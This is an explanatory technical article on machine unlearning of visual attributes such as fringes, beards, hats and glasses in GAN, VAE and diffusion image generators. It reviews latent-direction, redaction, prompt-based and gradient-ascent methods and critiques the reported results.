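# Removing visual attributes such as hair style or eye colour from image generators, and what small-scale tests can show

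## What does it mean to remove an attribute from an image generator?

An image generator is a computer model that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. An attribute is a visual property that can change while everything else in the image stays the same, such as hair style, eye colour or whether a person wears glasses. Removing an attribute means altering the trained model so that it stops producing, for example, beards or blue eyes, without changing the rest of its output.

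Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, tried to make a generator of celebrity portraits stop producing fringes. The generator, a network called ProgGAN, had learned from about 200,000 photographs, and a classifier found a fringe in 6.74% of the faces it produced. The researchers identified how a fringe is represented in the numbers from which the model builds each face, then trained the model further for about ten minutes on four graphics processors. Afterwards the classifier found a fringe in 0.42% of faces. Whether that counts as success depends on what "stop producing fringes" means, and there are several reasonable interpretations.

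### How the generators make an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image in a single pass. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, while training adjusts the generator to make the discriminator fail more often. After training, only the generator is used. Each latent vector produces one face, and nearby vectors usually produce similar faces.

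A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns a similar arrangement through compression. An encoder compresses each training image into a latent vector, with some random noise added, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the latent vectors close to a bell-shaped distribution. After training, the decoder alone can turn a random vector from that distribution into a new image. The length of the vector varies widely between models. *UNO*, a paper on fast unlearning methods (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025), uses 512 numbers for faces and two for handwritten digits.

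A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, M S and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard account. During training, a fixed procedure gradually turns each photograph into noise. Step t multiplies the picture by √α_t, a number slightly below one, and adds random noise with variance 1 − α_t, until after T steps almost nothing but noise remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise in these pictures. Generating a new image reverses the process, starting from pure noise and using the network's prediction to remove a little of it at each of the T steps. The starting noise is an array as large as the picture, or as large as a compressed version of it, so it is a less compact means of controlling a face than a GAN's latent vector.

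All three kinds can generate images from random numbers alone, and a model that does so is called unconditional. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion also take a prompt. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, which the denoising network uses at every step, so the prompt "a woman with a fringe" makes a fringe more likely. Unlearning in these systems is usually called concept erasure. The prompt makes the target easier to specify, because a word can replace a collection of example pictures, but it also makes removal harder, because users can request the target outright. An unconditional generator that shows a fringe once in 200 faces may be good enough for most purposes, but a text-to-image model has not lost the attribute if it still draws a fringe whenever someone types the word.

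### Unlearning and the retraining baseline

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned something, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually divide example images into a forget set, here faces with a fringe, and a retain set, faces without one. In most work, these are the model's training images. Moon and colleagues assume that the training images are unavailable and sort generated faces instead.

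The retraining baseline, which some papers call the oracle, is a model trained only on images without the target attribute. Panda and colleagues treat it as the ideal, meaning that an unlearned model should behave like one that never saw the unwanted data. Researchers look for alternatives because retraining takes so much computation. Moon and colleagues report that the ProgGAN baseline took about three days on eight graphics processors, while their own method took ten minutes on four. They describe the baseline as trained from scratch in their main text, but report in their appendix that it started from the finished model and continued training for 96,000 iterations on images without fringes. It may therefore have kept some of what the original model had learned about fringes.

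### Why an attribute is hard to specify

A list of file names is enough to specify a set of training images, but specifying a person takes slightly more. *LEGATO* (2026), a method for making a face generator forget one individual, starts from a single photograph of that person. Other photographs of the same person can then show whether the removal applies to the person or only to that photograph.

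A single photograph cannot show which attribute to remove. A picture of someone with a fringe also shows a particular face, age and lighting, and perhaps a hat, and nothing in it marks the hair on the forehead as the part to remove. Someone could outline the relevant pixels by hand in thousands of images, but Moon and colleagues dismiss this as too expensive. The remaining option is to compare many images that have the attribute with many that don't.

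That contrast is never clean, because the two groups always differ in other ways too. Most of this research uses CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020), a paper on searching for faces, counts 115,114 different combinations of those labels in CelebA, and the most common appears in only 358 images. Fringes appear with nearly every other attribute. Deleting every image labelled as having a fringe removes 30,709 photographs, 15% of the collection, along with the examples of hats, ages and poses in them. Moon and colleagues expect such a deletion to reduce the generator's fidelity and diversity, so they call their own retraining baseline less than ideal for attributes.

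Concept-erasure studies test objects far more often than attributes. Objects share some of these problems, since a moped also fills only part of a picture, but a street without a moped is still a complete street. Some attributes are similar, in that a face without glasses or a beard is still an ordinary face. Other attributes can only be replaced. An iris must have a colour, so removing blue means choosing another one.

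Removing an attribute also requires deciding which images count as showing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for copyrighted characters. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, or delete everything red, blue and human-shaped and lose far more than intended. A retraining baseline is therefore poorly defined unless the developer clearly specifies which images to leave out.

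People disagree surprisingly often about whether someone in a photo has a fringe. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images and disagreed about the fringe in 150 of them. Going by CelebA's own labels, a sample of that size would contain about 150 fringes, so there were roughly as many disputed cases as fringes. The annotators disagreed about glasses in only three images, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. This suggests that "remove glasses" is a much more clearly defined instruction than "remove the fringe", regardless of the model.

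### What should appear instead

If a generator must stop producing blue eyes, one possible goal is that no blue eyes appear. Images with brown eyes meet this goal, but so do images with closed eyes, sunglasses or faces too blurred to judge. Another goal is to specify a substitute, so that every face that would have had blue eyes gets brown ones. A third is to match the retraining baseline, a model trained only on images of people without blue eyes. The other eye colours should then appear about as often as they do in the remaining data.

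These goals give different populations of faces, and real counts show how different they are. A survey of 592 statistics students at the University of Delaware recorded both eye and hair colour. Snee published it in 1974, according to R Documentation's *Hair and Eye Color of Statistics Students*, and Gregory reprints the counts in *Contingency tables*. The arithmetic below uses the students as a stand-in for a training set.

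| | Brown eyes | Blue eyes | Hazel eyes | Green eyes | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 37% | 36% | 16% | 11% | 21% |
| All blue eyes become brown | 73% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 21% |
| Blue-eyed people deleted | 58% | 0% | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| Blue eyes recoloured to match others with the same hair colour | 53% | 0% | 26% | 21% | 21% |

The third row shows the result of matching the retraining baseline perfectly. Of the 127 blond students, 94 had blue eyes, so deleting the blue-eyed students also cuts the share of blond hair from 21% to 9%, which nobody requested. The last row comes closest to "everything else stays as it was". Hair keeps its old frequencies, and a blond student who loses blue eyes gets green ones more often than brown, because green is the most common colour among the other blonds (16 of 33). Ordinary retraining isn't designed to produce that row. For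 attributes, then, the baseline seems to me a doubtful target, though it is still useful for showing how a model behaves when it has seen very few examples of the attribute.

If no substitute is specified, what a model generates in place of a removed attribute depends on the geometry of its latent space. Mandal and Gottwald removed the digit 1 from their small VAE of handwritten digits, and the former 1s turned mostly into 8s and less often into 3s. The latent space had only two dimensions, so they could map all of it, and on that map the region of 1s shares its longest border with the region of 8s. Spreading the former 1s evenly over the remaining digits would require an extra term in the training objective and a classifier for every digit. When they cared about the substitute, they specified it, which they call replacement unlearning. They used this to make a diffusion model that takes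 class labels replace golden retrievers with Labradors in one run and with mopeds in another.

Digits and dogs are whole classes, but one of the face experiments shows the same ambiguity with attributes. The goal was to remove men with black or brown hair, which the model could have met by changing either the hair colour or the sex. After unlearning, it mostly kept the dark hair and produced women.

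In the fringe experiment, too, a model could match the baseline and still sometimes show the attribute. The classifier found fringes in 0.49% of the faces from Moon and colleagues' retraining baseline, slightly more than the 0.42% from the unlearned model. Some of these may be classifier errors, and others may come from fringes that the labels missed. CelebA contains some photographs twice, and Wu and colleagues found contradictory fringe labels in 111 of 5,068 such pairs, so a retain set built from those labels almost certainly includes some fringes. A model can also combine what it has learned into something absent from its training data, so Bogen and colleagues warn that retraining without certain images does not guarantee outputs without their content.

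### A formal definition

Mandal and Gottwald write the goal of not showing the target as an inequality and call it behavioural suppression:

P(sim(x, D_f) ≥ δ) ≤ ε

Here x is an image from the altered model and D_f is the forget set. sim measures how closely x resembles the forget set, and δ is the level of resemblance at which x counts as an instance of the target. P is the probability that the model generates such an image, and ε is the highest probability allowed. If ε is zero, the inequality means that the model never generates such an image.

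For an attribute, most of the difficulty is in choosing sim, the similarity measure. An ordinary measure would compare whole faces, and a woman with a fringe resembles the same woman without one far more than she resembles a bearded man with a fringe. The measure has to respond only to the forehead. In practice, a classifier serves as the measure, and the probability becomes the target ratio, which is the share of generated images in which the classifier finds the target attribute. Mandal and Gottwald set the tolerated share at 2% for digits and faces because their classifiers were about 98% accurate, so a lower figure would mean little.

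A fixed tolerance suits common attributes better than rare ones. One generator that Moon and colleagues tested, a StyleGAN trained on a different set of faces, showed hats in 2.10% of its images before any unlearning, so it would nearly have met the tolerance.

The inequality also places no condition on the other images. When Mandal and Gottwald tried the crudest method on their face model, pushing its parameters away from the forget set, the model broke down and produced plain white pictures. These satisfy the definition because they contain no male faces, which were the target. They therefore also require that the images keep their quality, that the retain set keep its influence on the model, and that the process take few training steps. Satisfying the inequality also doesn't show that the model has lost the information it would need to produce the target, which has to be tested separately.

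### Why researchers remove things, and why they test on faces

Bogen and colleagues trace research on removing information from models to privacy, particularly the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Copyright and safety became concerns later, with generative models. Panda and colleagues cite biased, violent and obscene images. A fringe raises none of these concerns, but it is a harmless stand-in for a property that is small and local and occurs alongside much that should stay.

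Faces became the usual test case largely because the labels already existed. *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) compares the main collections. VGGFace2 has 3.3 million images labelled for 11 attributes, while Labelled Faces in the Wild has 13,200 images labelled for 74. CelebA had the most individual labels, 8 million, until MAAD-Face reached 123.9 million by using classifiers to transfer labels from older collections to new images. The survey *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (2022) names CelebA as the most widely used large face collection in research on editing attributes with GANs.

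Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, introduced CelebA and had a professional labelling company label the images. Their classifier agreed with the labels on 95% of test images for fringes and 99% for glasses, but only 73% for straight hair. Such labels let a researcher build the forget set, train the retraining baseline and count how often the attribute still appears after removal. FFHQ, a set of 70,000 sharper portraits, has no attribute labels, so Moon and colleagues could not train a baseline for it.

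The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists all the CelebA labels. Nine describe the hair on the head: Bald, Bangs (a fringe), Black Hair, Blond Hair, Brown Hair, Gray Hair, Receding Hairline, Straight Hair and Wavy Hair. Another five describe facial hair: 5 o'Clock Shadow, Goatee, Mustache, No Beard and Sideburns. Apart from eyebrow labels, the only labels for the eye region are Narrow Eyes, Bags Under Eyes and Eyeglasses, so CelebA has no label for eye colour.

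The hair labels vary in quality. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed about straight hair in 369 of 1,000 images and about grey hair in 37. CelebA labels only the absence of a beard, so an image whose No Beard label is set to false should show one. Wu and colleagues checked 500 such images and judged the label wrong in 39% of them. Short stubble was a common source of doubt. Moon and colleagues count 33,441 images with a beard in CelebA. If the error rate holds across the collection, about 13,000 of those show no clear beard.

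Anyone who wants to remove blue eyes first has to label images by eye colour. *Towards a complete 3D morphable model of the human head* (2019) did this by cropping the eye regions from photographs in the AgeDB collection, sorting them by hand into seven colours and training a classifier that reached about 92% accuracy. Each crop was 64 × 64 pixels. Mandal and Gottwald's face model uses the same resolution for the entire face, which leaves only a few pixels for each iris.

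## How is an attribute removed through the latent space of a GAN or VAE?

A GAN or VAE builds each face from a latent vector, so changing the vector changes the face. To edit images, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) averaged the latent vectors of images with a visual property and subtracted the average for images without it. This gives a latent direction that strengthens the property when added to a vector and weakens it when subtracted. Subtracting the direction for a fringe, for example, can remove the fringe from a face, but the generator is unchanged and may produce a fringe again from the next random vector. Moon and colleagues made the edit permanent by training the generator to produce the edited face whenever it receives the unedited vector. They present their method as the first framework for unlearning features in pre-trained GANs and VAEs.

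### Finding the direction

A user looks through a batch of generated faces and marks the ones with a fringe. The marked faces become the forget set, and the rest become the retain set. The generator made each face from a known latent vector, so each mark also labels a vector, and the method doesn't need the original training photographs. In the main experiments, a classifier replaced the user and sorted 5,000 generated faces, and the same classifier later scored the results. At ProgGAN's fringe rate of 6.74%, about 337 of the 5,000 faces would have a fringe.

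The next step is the subtraction:

z_e = (mean latent vector of the forget set) − (mean latent vector of the retain set)

Averaging over hundreds of faces cancels most differences unrelated to the fringe. For example, head position drops out of z_e if equal numbers of people in both groups turn their heads to the left, but anything more common among faces with a fringe remains.

To decide whether a new random vector z will produce a fringe, the method projects it onto the direction, which measures how far z extends that way:

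p = (z · z_e) / ‖z_e‖

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖z_e‖ is the length of z_e. If p reaches a threshold t, the vector counts as having the target attribute, and the method moves it back along the direction until its projection equals t.

In a simplified example, the latent vector has only two numbers, the direction is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The vector (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, which is 1.5 above the threshold, so its image counts as having a fringe. Subtracting 1.5 × (1, 0) gives (0.5, 1). The second number, which might control the angle of the head, stays the same. A vector such as (0.2, 1), whose projection is below the threshold, isn't changed. In a real generator the vector has hundreds of numbers, and the direction usually involves all of them a little.

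The published formula for the shift multiplies the excess by z_e, so a reimplementation works as intended only if z_e has length one. If z_e is (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), the projection is still 2 but the shift doubles, and (2, 1) moves to (−1, 1), far beyond the threshold.

Moon and colleagues describe the threshold as the average projection of the marked and unmarked vectors. This could mean the midpoint between the two group averages or the average over all 5,000 vectors. Only about 337 of the vectors produce faces with a fringe, so on the second reading the threshold would be close to the average for faces without one, and nearly half of all random vectors would exceed it.

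### Training the generator

Training uses two copies of the generator. One copy, f, stays fixed and supplies the images to imitate. The other, g, starts out identical and changes. Let s be 1 if a random vector z reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and let z′ be the shifted vector. The method minimises three losses:

L_recon = (1 − s) ‖g(z) − f(z)‖₁

L_unlearn = s ‖g(z) − f(z′)‖₁

L_percep = s (1 − MS-SSIM(g(z), f(z′)))

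The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images. The reconstruction loss, L_recon, applies to vectors below the threshold and keeps their faces unchanged. The unlearning loss, L_unlearn, applies to the other vectors and moves each face towards its edited version. In the example above, g learns to turn (2, 1) into the face that f makes from (0.5, 1).

Pixel differences alone tend to produce blurry images, because a blurred compromise is rarely very wrong at any single pixel. The perceptual loss, L_percep, counters this with MS-SSIM, a similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. The total is

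L = α (L_unlearn + L_percep) + L_recon

where the weight α sets how much removal counts against preservation.

The shift moves every vector above the threshold t to the threshold, so (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0.8, 1) all have the same target face. This teaches the generator to ignore how far past t a vector lies along the direction. That is the aim if the direction affects only the fringe, but if it also affects age or hair length, the generated faces will vary less in those too.

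Two of the generators needed small adjustments to the method. StyleGAN first passes its random vector through a mapping network, which produces a second latent vector. Moon and colleagues looked for the direction among these second vectors and left the mapping network unchanged. VDVAE, a deep VAE, has latent variables at many layers, and Moon and colleagues joined the variables from several layers into one long vector.

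Removing fringes from ProgGAN with different combinations of losses shows what each loss contributes. Image quality is measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images, as a group, are more like real ones. The unlearning loss alone cut the target ratio to 0.08% but raised FID from 48.05 to 52.48. Adding the reconstruction loss gave a ratio of 0.38% and an FID of 50.93, and using all three losses gave 0.42% and 49.82. The two added losses therefore improved image quality but left slightly more fringes.

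The weight α has a similar effect:

| α | Faces with a fringe | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.74% | 48.05 |
| 1 | 5.36% | 48.41 |
| 2 | 1.08% | 49.09 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 49.82 |
| 4 | 0.21% | 49.93 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 50.57 |

At α = 1 most of the fringes remain, and the largest drop comes between 1 and 2. At α = 5 the classifier found a fringe in about one face in 10,000. The row for α = 3 matches the main result, but the appendix lists α = 300 as the setting for both face datasets. The learning rates in the appendix are also a tenth of those in the main text. Someone repeating the experiment would have to find working values by trial and error.

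### The results for faces

These results come from an earlier generation of models. ProgGAN dates from 2017 and the StyleGAN paper from 2019. The baseline columns are empty for StyleGAN because its training photographs have no attribute labels.

| Generator | Attribute | Target ratio: original | Unlearned | Baseline | FID: original | Unlearned | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | Fringe | 3.36% | 0.28% | 0.21% | 82.92 | 85.21 | 84.09 |
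| VDVAE | Beard | 7.22% | 2.41% | 1.09% | 82.92 | 86.15 | 84.49 |
| ProgGAN | Fringe | 6.74% | 0.42% | 0.49% | 48.05 | 49.82 | 51.37 |
| ProgGAN | Beard | 3.02% | 1.01% | 0.98% | 48.05 | 49.80 | 49.78 |
| StyleGAN | Fringe | 4.48% | 0.26% | – | 20.97 | 25.88 | – |
| StyleGAN | Beard | 21.96% | 1.37% | – | 20.93 | 25.12 | – |
| StyleGAN | Hat | 2.10% | 0.12% | – | 21.00 | 24.75 | – |
| StyleGAN | Glasses | 6.16% | 0.19% | – | 20.86 | 23.86 | – |

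In six of the eight rows, the share of images with the attribute fell by at least 90%. For beards in VDVAE and ProgGAN, a third of the original share remained. ProgGAN's remaining share matches its baseline, so about 1% may be the classifier's false positive rate for beards. False positives don't explain the VDVAE result, because the unlearned model produced more than twice as many beards as its baseline. Moon and colleagues describe the unlearned models as similar to the baseline for every attribute, which is too generous for beards in VDVAE.

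The original ratios are surprisingly low. In CelebA, 15% of the photographs are labelled as having a fringe and about 17% as having a beard, but the classifier found each attribute in only 3% to 7% of generated faces. Either the generators underproduce both attributes or the classifier misses many cases. If it misses them before unlearning, it probably misses some afterwards too.

Moon and colleagues computed every model's FID against the complete training set, including images with fringes and beards, so even a perfect removal should raise FID slightly. But most of the rise for StyleGAN seems to come from the extra training making the generator worse in general. Removing hats, which appeared in 2% of its images, raised FID by 3.75, while removing beards, which appeared in 22%, raised it by 4.19. If the missing attribute were the main cause, removing beards would have raised FID far more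 than removing hats.

The method's clearest advantage is that it needs little processor time. Based on the run times given earlier, unlearning with ProgGAN took 40 processor-minutes, compared with roughly 576 processor-hours for its baseline. The baseline for VDVAE took two days on four processors. StyleGAN's original training took six days and 14 hours on eight processors, and retraining it without an attribute would also require someone to label the photographs first.

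The ProgGAN baseline is a weaker standard than the comparison suggests. According to the appendix, it started from the finished model, which had already trained on all the photographs, including those with fringes. It then trained for the same number of iterations on only the photographs without fringes. A generator that had never seen a fringe might have scored lower than 0.49% or had a different FID.

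### GAN methods that don't use a latent direction

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, removed unwanted images by resuming ordinary GAN training with different examples. They took the unwanted photographs out of the group that the discriminator learns to accept as real and put them in with the generated images, which it learns to reject:

p_fake = λ p_G + (1 − λ) p_Ω

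Here p_G is the distribution of generated images, p_Ω is the distribution of unwanted images, and λ sets the mixture of the two. The discriminator learns to reject even real photographs that show the target, so the generator gains nothing by producing images that show it. A smaller λ removes more of the target but lowers image quality more. The developer can specify the target with example images, a yes-or-no check on each image, or a classifier that also guides the discriminator. All three methods require the training set.

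They distinguish this goal, which they call redaction, from deleting data and retraining. Their example is a bell curve fitted to 80 numbers, with everything beyond 1.5 in either direction forbidden. Deleting the forbidden numbers and refitting makes the curve narrower, but its tails still cover the forbidden region. For a large sample, the share of the curve in that region would fall only from about 13% to 4%. Retraining a generator without an attribute can fail in the same way, because the form of the model may cause it to generate what the data no longer contain.

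Most of the experiments concern digits and objects. The one test on CelebA attributes used a small 64 × 64 pixel GAN and targeted two combinations at once, black hair in a blurry picture and brown hair with glasses. Out of 50,000 generated images, 83 (0.166%) showed one of these combinations at first, and between 19 and 34 (0.038% to 0.068%) did after five passes through the training data. This is weak evidence about a common attribute such as a fringe, and the generator could avoid these combinations by changing the hair colour, the glasses or the blur.

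Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt then Unlearn*, work without the training set, as Moon and colleagues do, but look for a direction among the generator's weights instead of its latent vectors. They start with 1,000 generated images, sorted by a classifier into those with and without the attribute. First they train several copies of the generator on the images with the attribute, until the copies produce almost nothing else. Few such images are available, so a penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most. Then they train the original generator on the images without the attribute, adding a second penalty that keeps its weights away from those of the copies. The version that usually worked best was

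L_repulsion = exp(−c ‖θ − θ_N‖²)

where θ stands for the weights of the generator in training, θ_N for the weights of a copy, and c for a constant. The penalty equals 1 if the two sets of weights coincide and approaches zero as they move apart.

The simplest way to use such a direction is to move the weights directly away from the copies, with no further training. For fringes, this scored almost as well as the full method, with a 90% reduction and an FID of 11.54, but it also removed feminine features from the faces. For glasses, it raised FID to 23.70, compared with 9.66 for the full method. Training on images without the attribute keeps the faces intact. Without the repulsion penalty, the reduction in hats was 85% instead of 94%.

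They tested the method on StyleGAN2 with CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, at 256 × 256 pixels. Before unlearning, FID was 5.3.

| Attribute | Reduction after unlearning | Reduction after retraining | FID after unlearning | FID after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe | 90% | 84% | 11.16 | 7.58 |
| Hat | 94% | 99% | 9.45 | 6.35 |
| Baldness | 94% | 72% | 11.07 | 7.18 |
| Glasses | 94% | 59% | 9.66 | 6.50 |

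The retraining baseline produces better images here than unlearning does, but it often removes less of the attribute. When a generator was trained from scratch without photographs of glasses, the classifier still detected 41% as many glasses in its images as in the original generator's. Labelling errors probably don't explain this, since people rarely disagree about whether a face has glasses. The classifier may have mistaken shadows or dark eyes for frames. In that case, the 94% for unlearning would include some faces that never had glasses but no longer fooled the classifier.

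Text prompts can replace the marked images. In *Prompting Forgetting*, Nagasubramaniam, Karamchandani and colleagues (2025) removed hairstyles from StyleGAN2 with prompts such as "purple hair". They argue that finding a meaningful latent direction for every dataset doesn't scale. Their method uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. For each prompt, they also train a small network called a latent mapper, which calculates a separate edit for each face. The mapper can add purple hair to almost any face, so the target attribute doesn't have to appear among random samples.

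Removal then takes two phases. In the first, the mapper adds purple hair to eight random faces, and the change from the plain to the edited pictures gives a reference direction in CLIP's space. In the second, a fixed generator and a trainable one receive the same edited latent vectors. The fixed generator keeps producing purple hair, and training pushes the trainable one's faces away from it, along the reference direction. Two further losses preserve the picture's general appearance and the person's identity. The printed formula has a sign error. The reference direction runs towards purple hair and the desired change runs away from it, yet the loss is lowest when they agree, so one of the two has to be reversed.

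The tests cover four hairstyles, purple hair and spectacles at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to score how likely each image was to match the prompt. They reported the change in score after unlearning as a fraction of the original gap between edited faces and random ones, so 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the gap. Afros reached 0.89, curly long hair 0.85, mohawks 0.81, purple hair 0.74, spectacles 0.73 and bob cuts 0.70. With a different scoring model, bob cuts fell to 0.39, so the evidence for that hairstyle is weak. Removing purple hair changed the scores for spectacles, afros and surprised expressions by at most 1.2%. A new mapper trained on "purple hair" after the removal did not bring the colour back.

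This approach depends on CLIP recognising the attribute, and the developers warn that prompts CLIP represents poorly won't work well. It also shifts some of the work to building mappers, since every new prompt requires a new one.

A developer who can't change the generator can still filter its output. Panda and Prathosh (2023), in *FAST*, calculate the same difference between averages and the same kind of threshold as Moon and colleagues, then discard any latent vector above that threshold. This leaves the generator fully able to produce fringes, and Kong and Chaudhuri object to filters because anyone who receives the model can leave them out.

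| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Attributes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent direction | Marked generated images | Generator weights | Fringe, beard, hat, glasses |
| Data redaction | Training set and a description of the target | Generator and discriminator weights | Two combinations of hair colour with blur or glasses |
| Repulsion from adapted copies | Marked generated images and the discriminator | Generator and discriminator weights | Fringe, hat, baldness, glasses |
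| Text prompt | CLIP and a trained mapper | Image-building layers of the generator | Hairstyles, purple hair, spectacles, make-up |
| Filter | Marked images and access to latent vectors | Nothing inside the generator | Fringe, hat |

There is less research on removing hairstyles than citations suggest. In a passage on diffusion models in *IREU*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) write that researchers have applied unlearning to fine-grained attributes such as hairstyles and hats. Neither of the two works they cite shows the removal of a hairstyle from a diffusion model. Moon and colleagues tested only GANs and VAEs, and *Ferrari* (2024) is a method for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

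Shi and colleagues themselves remove people, and much of the recent work on latent spaces does the same. *LEGATO* builds on GUIDE, an earlier method that starts from one photograph. GUIDE finds the latent vector of the average face and the vector of the person, then sets a target on the opposite side of the average:

w_t = w̄ − d (w_u − w̄) / ‖w_u − w̄‖

Here w̄ is the average face, w_u the person and d the distance beyond the average. The generator learns to produce the face at w_t when given w_u. *LEGATO* keeps this target but trains small added modules instead of the generator's own weights, which cuts the number of trained parameters by 95%. The formula changes everything distinctive about the face at once, so it suits removing a person but not a single attribute.

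### When one direction is not enough

Moon and colleagues' method uses its direction twice, first to sort the latent vectors and then to choose the replacement faces. Sorting errors do more damage here than in a filter, where missing a fringe lets one picture through. In this method, the reconstruction loss trains the generator to preserve every fringe that the threshold misses.

The AUC measures this sorting as the probability that a random vector with the attribute has a larger projection than a random vector without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUC was 0.89 for fringes and 0.81 for beards in ProgGAN, and 0.84 for fringes and 0.83 for beards in VDVAE. Beards survived much better than fringes in VDVAE despite the nearly equal scores, so sorting can't fully explain the difference.

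A rough calculation shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose the projections of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.89. A threshold midway between the two groups' averages would miss about 19% of the fringes, leaving fringes on 1.3% of all faces. A threshold at the overall average would miss about 5%, leaving fringes on 0.35% of all faces, which is close to the measured 0.42%. It would also alter about 45% of the faces that had no fringe, though many of them only slightly. If the experiment used the overall average, the low target ratio came partly from editing many faces without fringes.

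The replacement step can fail even when the sorting works. Suppose blunt fringes lie around (2, 0), side-swept fringes around (0, 2) and faces without a fringe around (0, 0). If both styles are equally common, the average fringe is at (1, 1), so the direction runs diagonally between the two. With the threshold at the midpoint, a blunt fringe at (2, 0) counts as a target and moves to (1.5, −0.5). That is still much closer to the blunt fringes than to the faces without a fringe, so the generator learns to replace one blunt fringe with another. If the two styles lay on opposite sides of the faces without a fringe, at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), their average would coincide with the average of those faces and there would be no direction to move along.

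Panda and Prathosh provide some evidence that targets differ in this respect. With 20 marked images of each kind, the difference between averages detected fringes in StyleGAN2 with an AUC of 0.90 and hats with 0.84. The filter caught 91% of the fringes and 77% of the hats. Hats vary more in shape and position, which may be why they are harder to capture. The AUC was only about 0.7 for the handwritten digits 5 and 8 in a simpler GAN. Finding the direction with a support vector machine, which looks for the best flat boundary between two groups, helped slightly with the faces and not at all with the digits. Learning a new latent space raised the AUC for the digit 5 to 0.83, so part of the problem was how the original space arranged the digits.

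A single direction can fail to remove a hair attribute that takes many forms. "Curly" covers different lengths and colours, and a beard can be stubble or reach the chest. With eye colour, moving away from blue could produce an in-between colour that people don't have, because the average of all other eyes mixes brown, green and hazel. None of these GAN experiments removed an eye colour, so this is untested. The latent mapper avoids part of the difficulty by calculating a different edit for each face, but it still represents the removal as one direction in CLIP's space. Data redaction and repulsion from adapted copies need no latent direction, but they need examples that cover the different forms of the attribute, because a discriminator trained only on blunt fringes may not reject side-swept ones.

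## How is an attribute removed with example images?

A developer who wants to remove glasses may have photographs of people with and without them, but no latent direction for glasses and no prompt that names them, as is usual with an unconditional diffusion model. The photographs can still guide changes to the model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Training reduces a loss, which for a diffusion model is the error in its noise predictions. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so ordinary training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient.

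Most of the evidence on these methods concerns digits, objects or individual people. Only Panda and colleagues count how often hats, glasses and fringes still appear after removal.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

θ_new = θ + η g_f

Here θ is the weights, g_f is the average gradient over the forget set, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each step makes the model slightly worse at predicting the noise in faces with glasses, which should make it less likely to generate such faces.

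The loss has no upper limit, so the predictions can keep getting worse and the process has no natural end. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that the predicted noise keeps growing and the model eventually forgets the retain set too. The weights that produce glasses also help to produce eyes and skin, so a step that spoils faces with glasses tends to spoil other faces.

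When Mandal and Gottwald used gradient ascent to remove the digit 1 from their small VAE, the 1s disappeared almost at once, but so did the other digits. FID rose from 20.7 to 612.3. Alternating each ascent step with an ordinary training step on the retain set still gave an FID of 266.9. Alberti and colleagues tried to make a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ forget single photographs of celebrities. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, FID had risen from 30.3 to 334.3.

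The mildest alternative is fine-tuning, which here means continuing ordinary training on the retain set alone. In the celebrity experiment, it improved FID to 19.6 but didn't remove the faces. To check whether the faces remained, the researchers partly covered each target photograph with noise, let the model restore it and measured how closely the result matched the original. The similarity score (SSCD) was 0.87 both before and after fine-tuning.

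A way of rewriting the loss helps to explain this failure. If k of the n training images belong to the forget set, then

L_retain = n/(n − k) · L_all − k/(n − k) · L_forget

where each L is an average loss over the named images. The original training has already reduced L_all, so what fine-tuning adds is mainly the second term, a weak form of gradient ascent. For one face among 30,000, its weight is 1/29,999. For the 30,709 photographs with a fringe in CelebA, it is about 0.18, more than 5,000 times as large. Fine-tuning should therefore work much better on a common attribute than on a single photograph. An intermediate case fits this pattern: when Alberti and colleagues added a picture of a T-shirt to a set of handwritten digits at a rate of 1%, 300 steps of fine-tuning cut the share of T-shirts in the output from 0.74% to 0.04%.

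The paper's own method, SISS, gives the second term more weight but limits its gradient to about a tenth of the size of the first term's, so that the ascent doesn't overwhelm the first term. Across six celebrity faces, the main version reduced the similarity score to 0.36 with an FID of 25.1.

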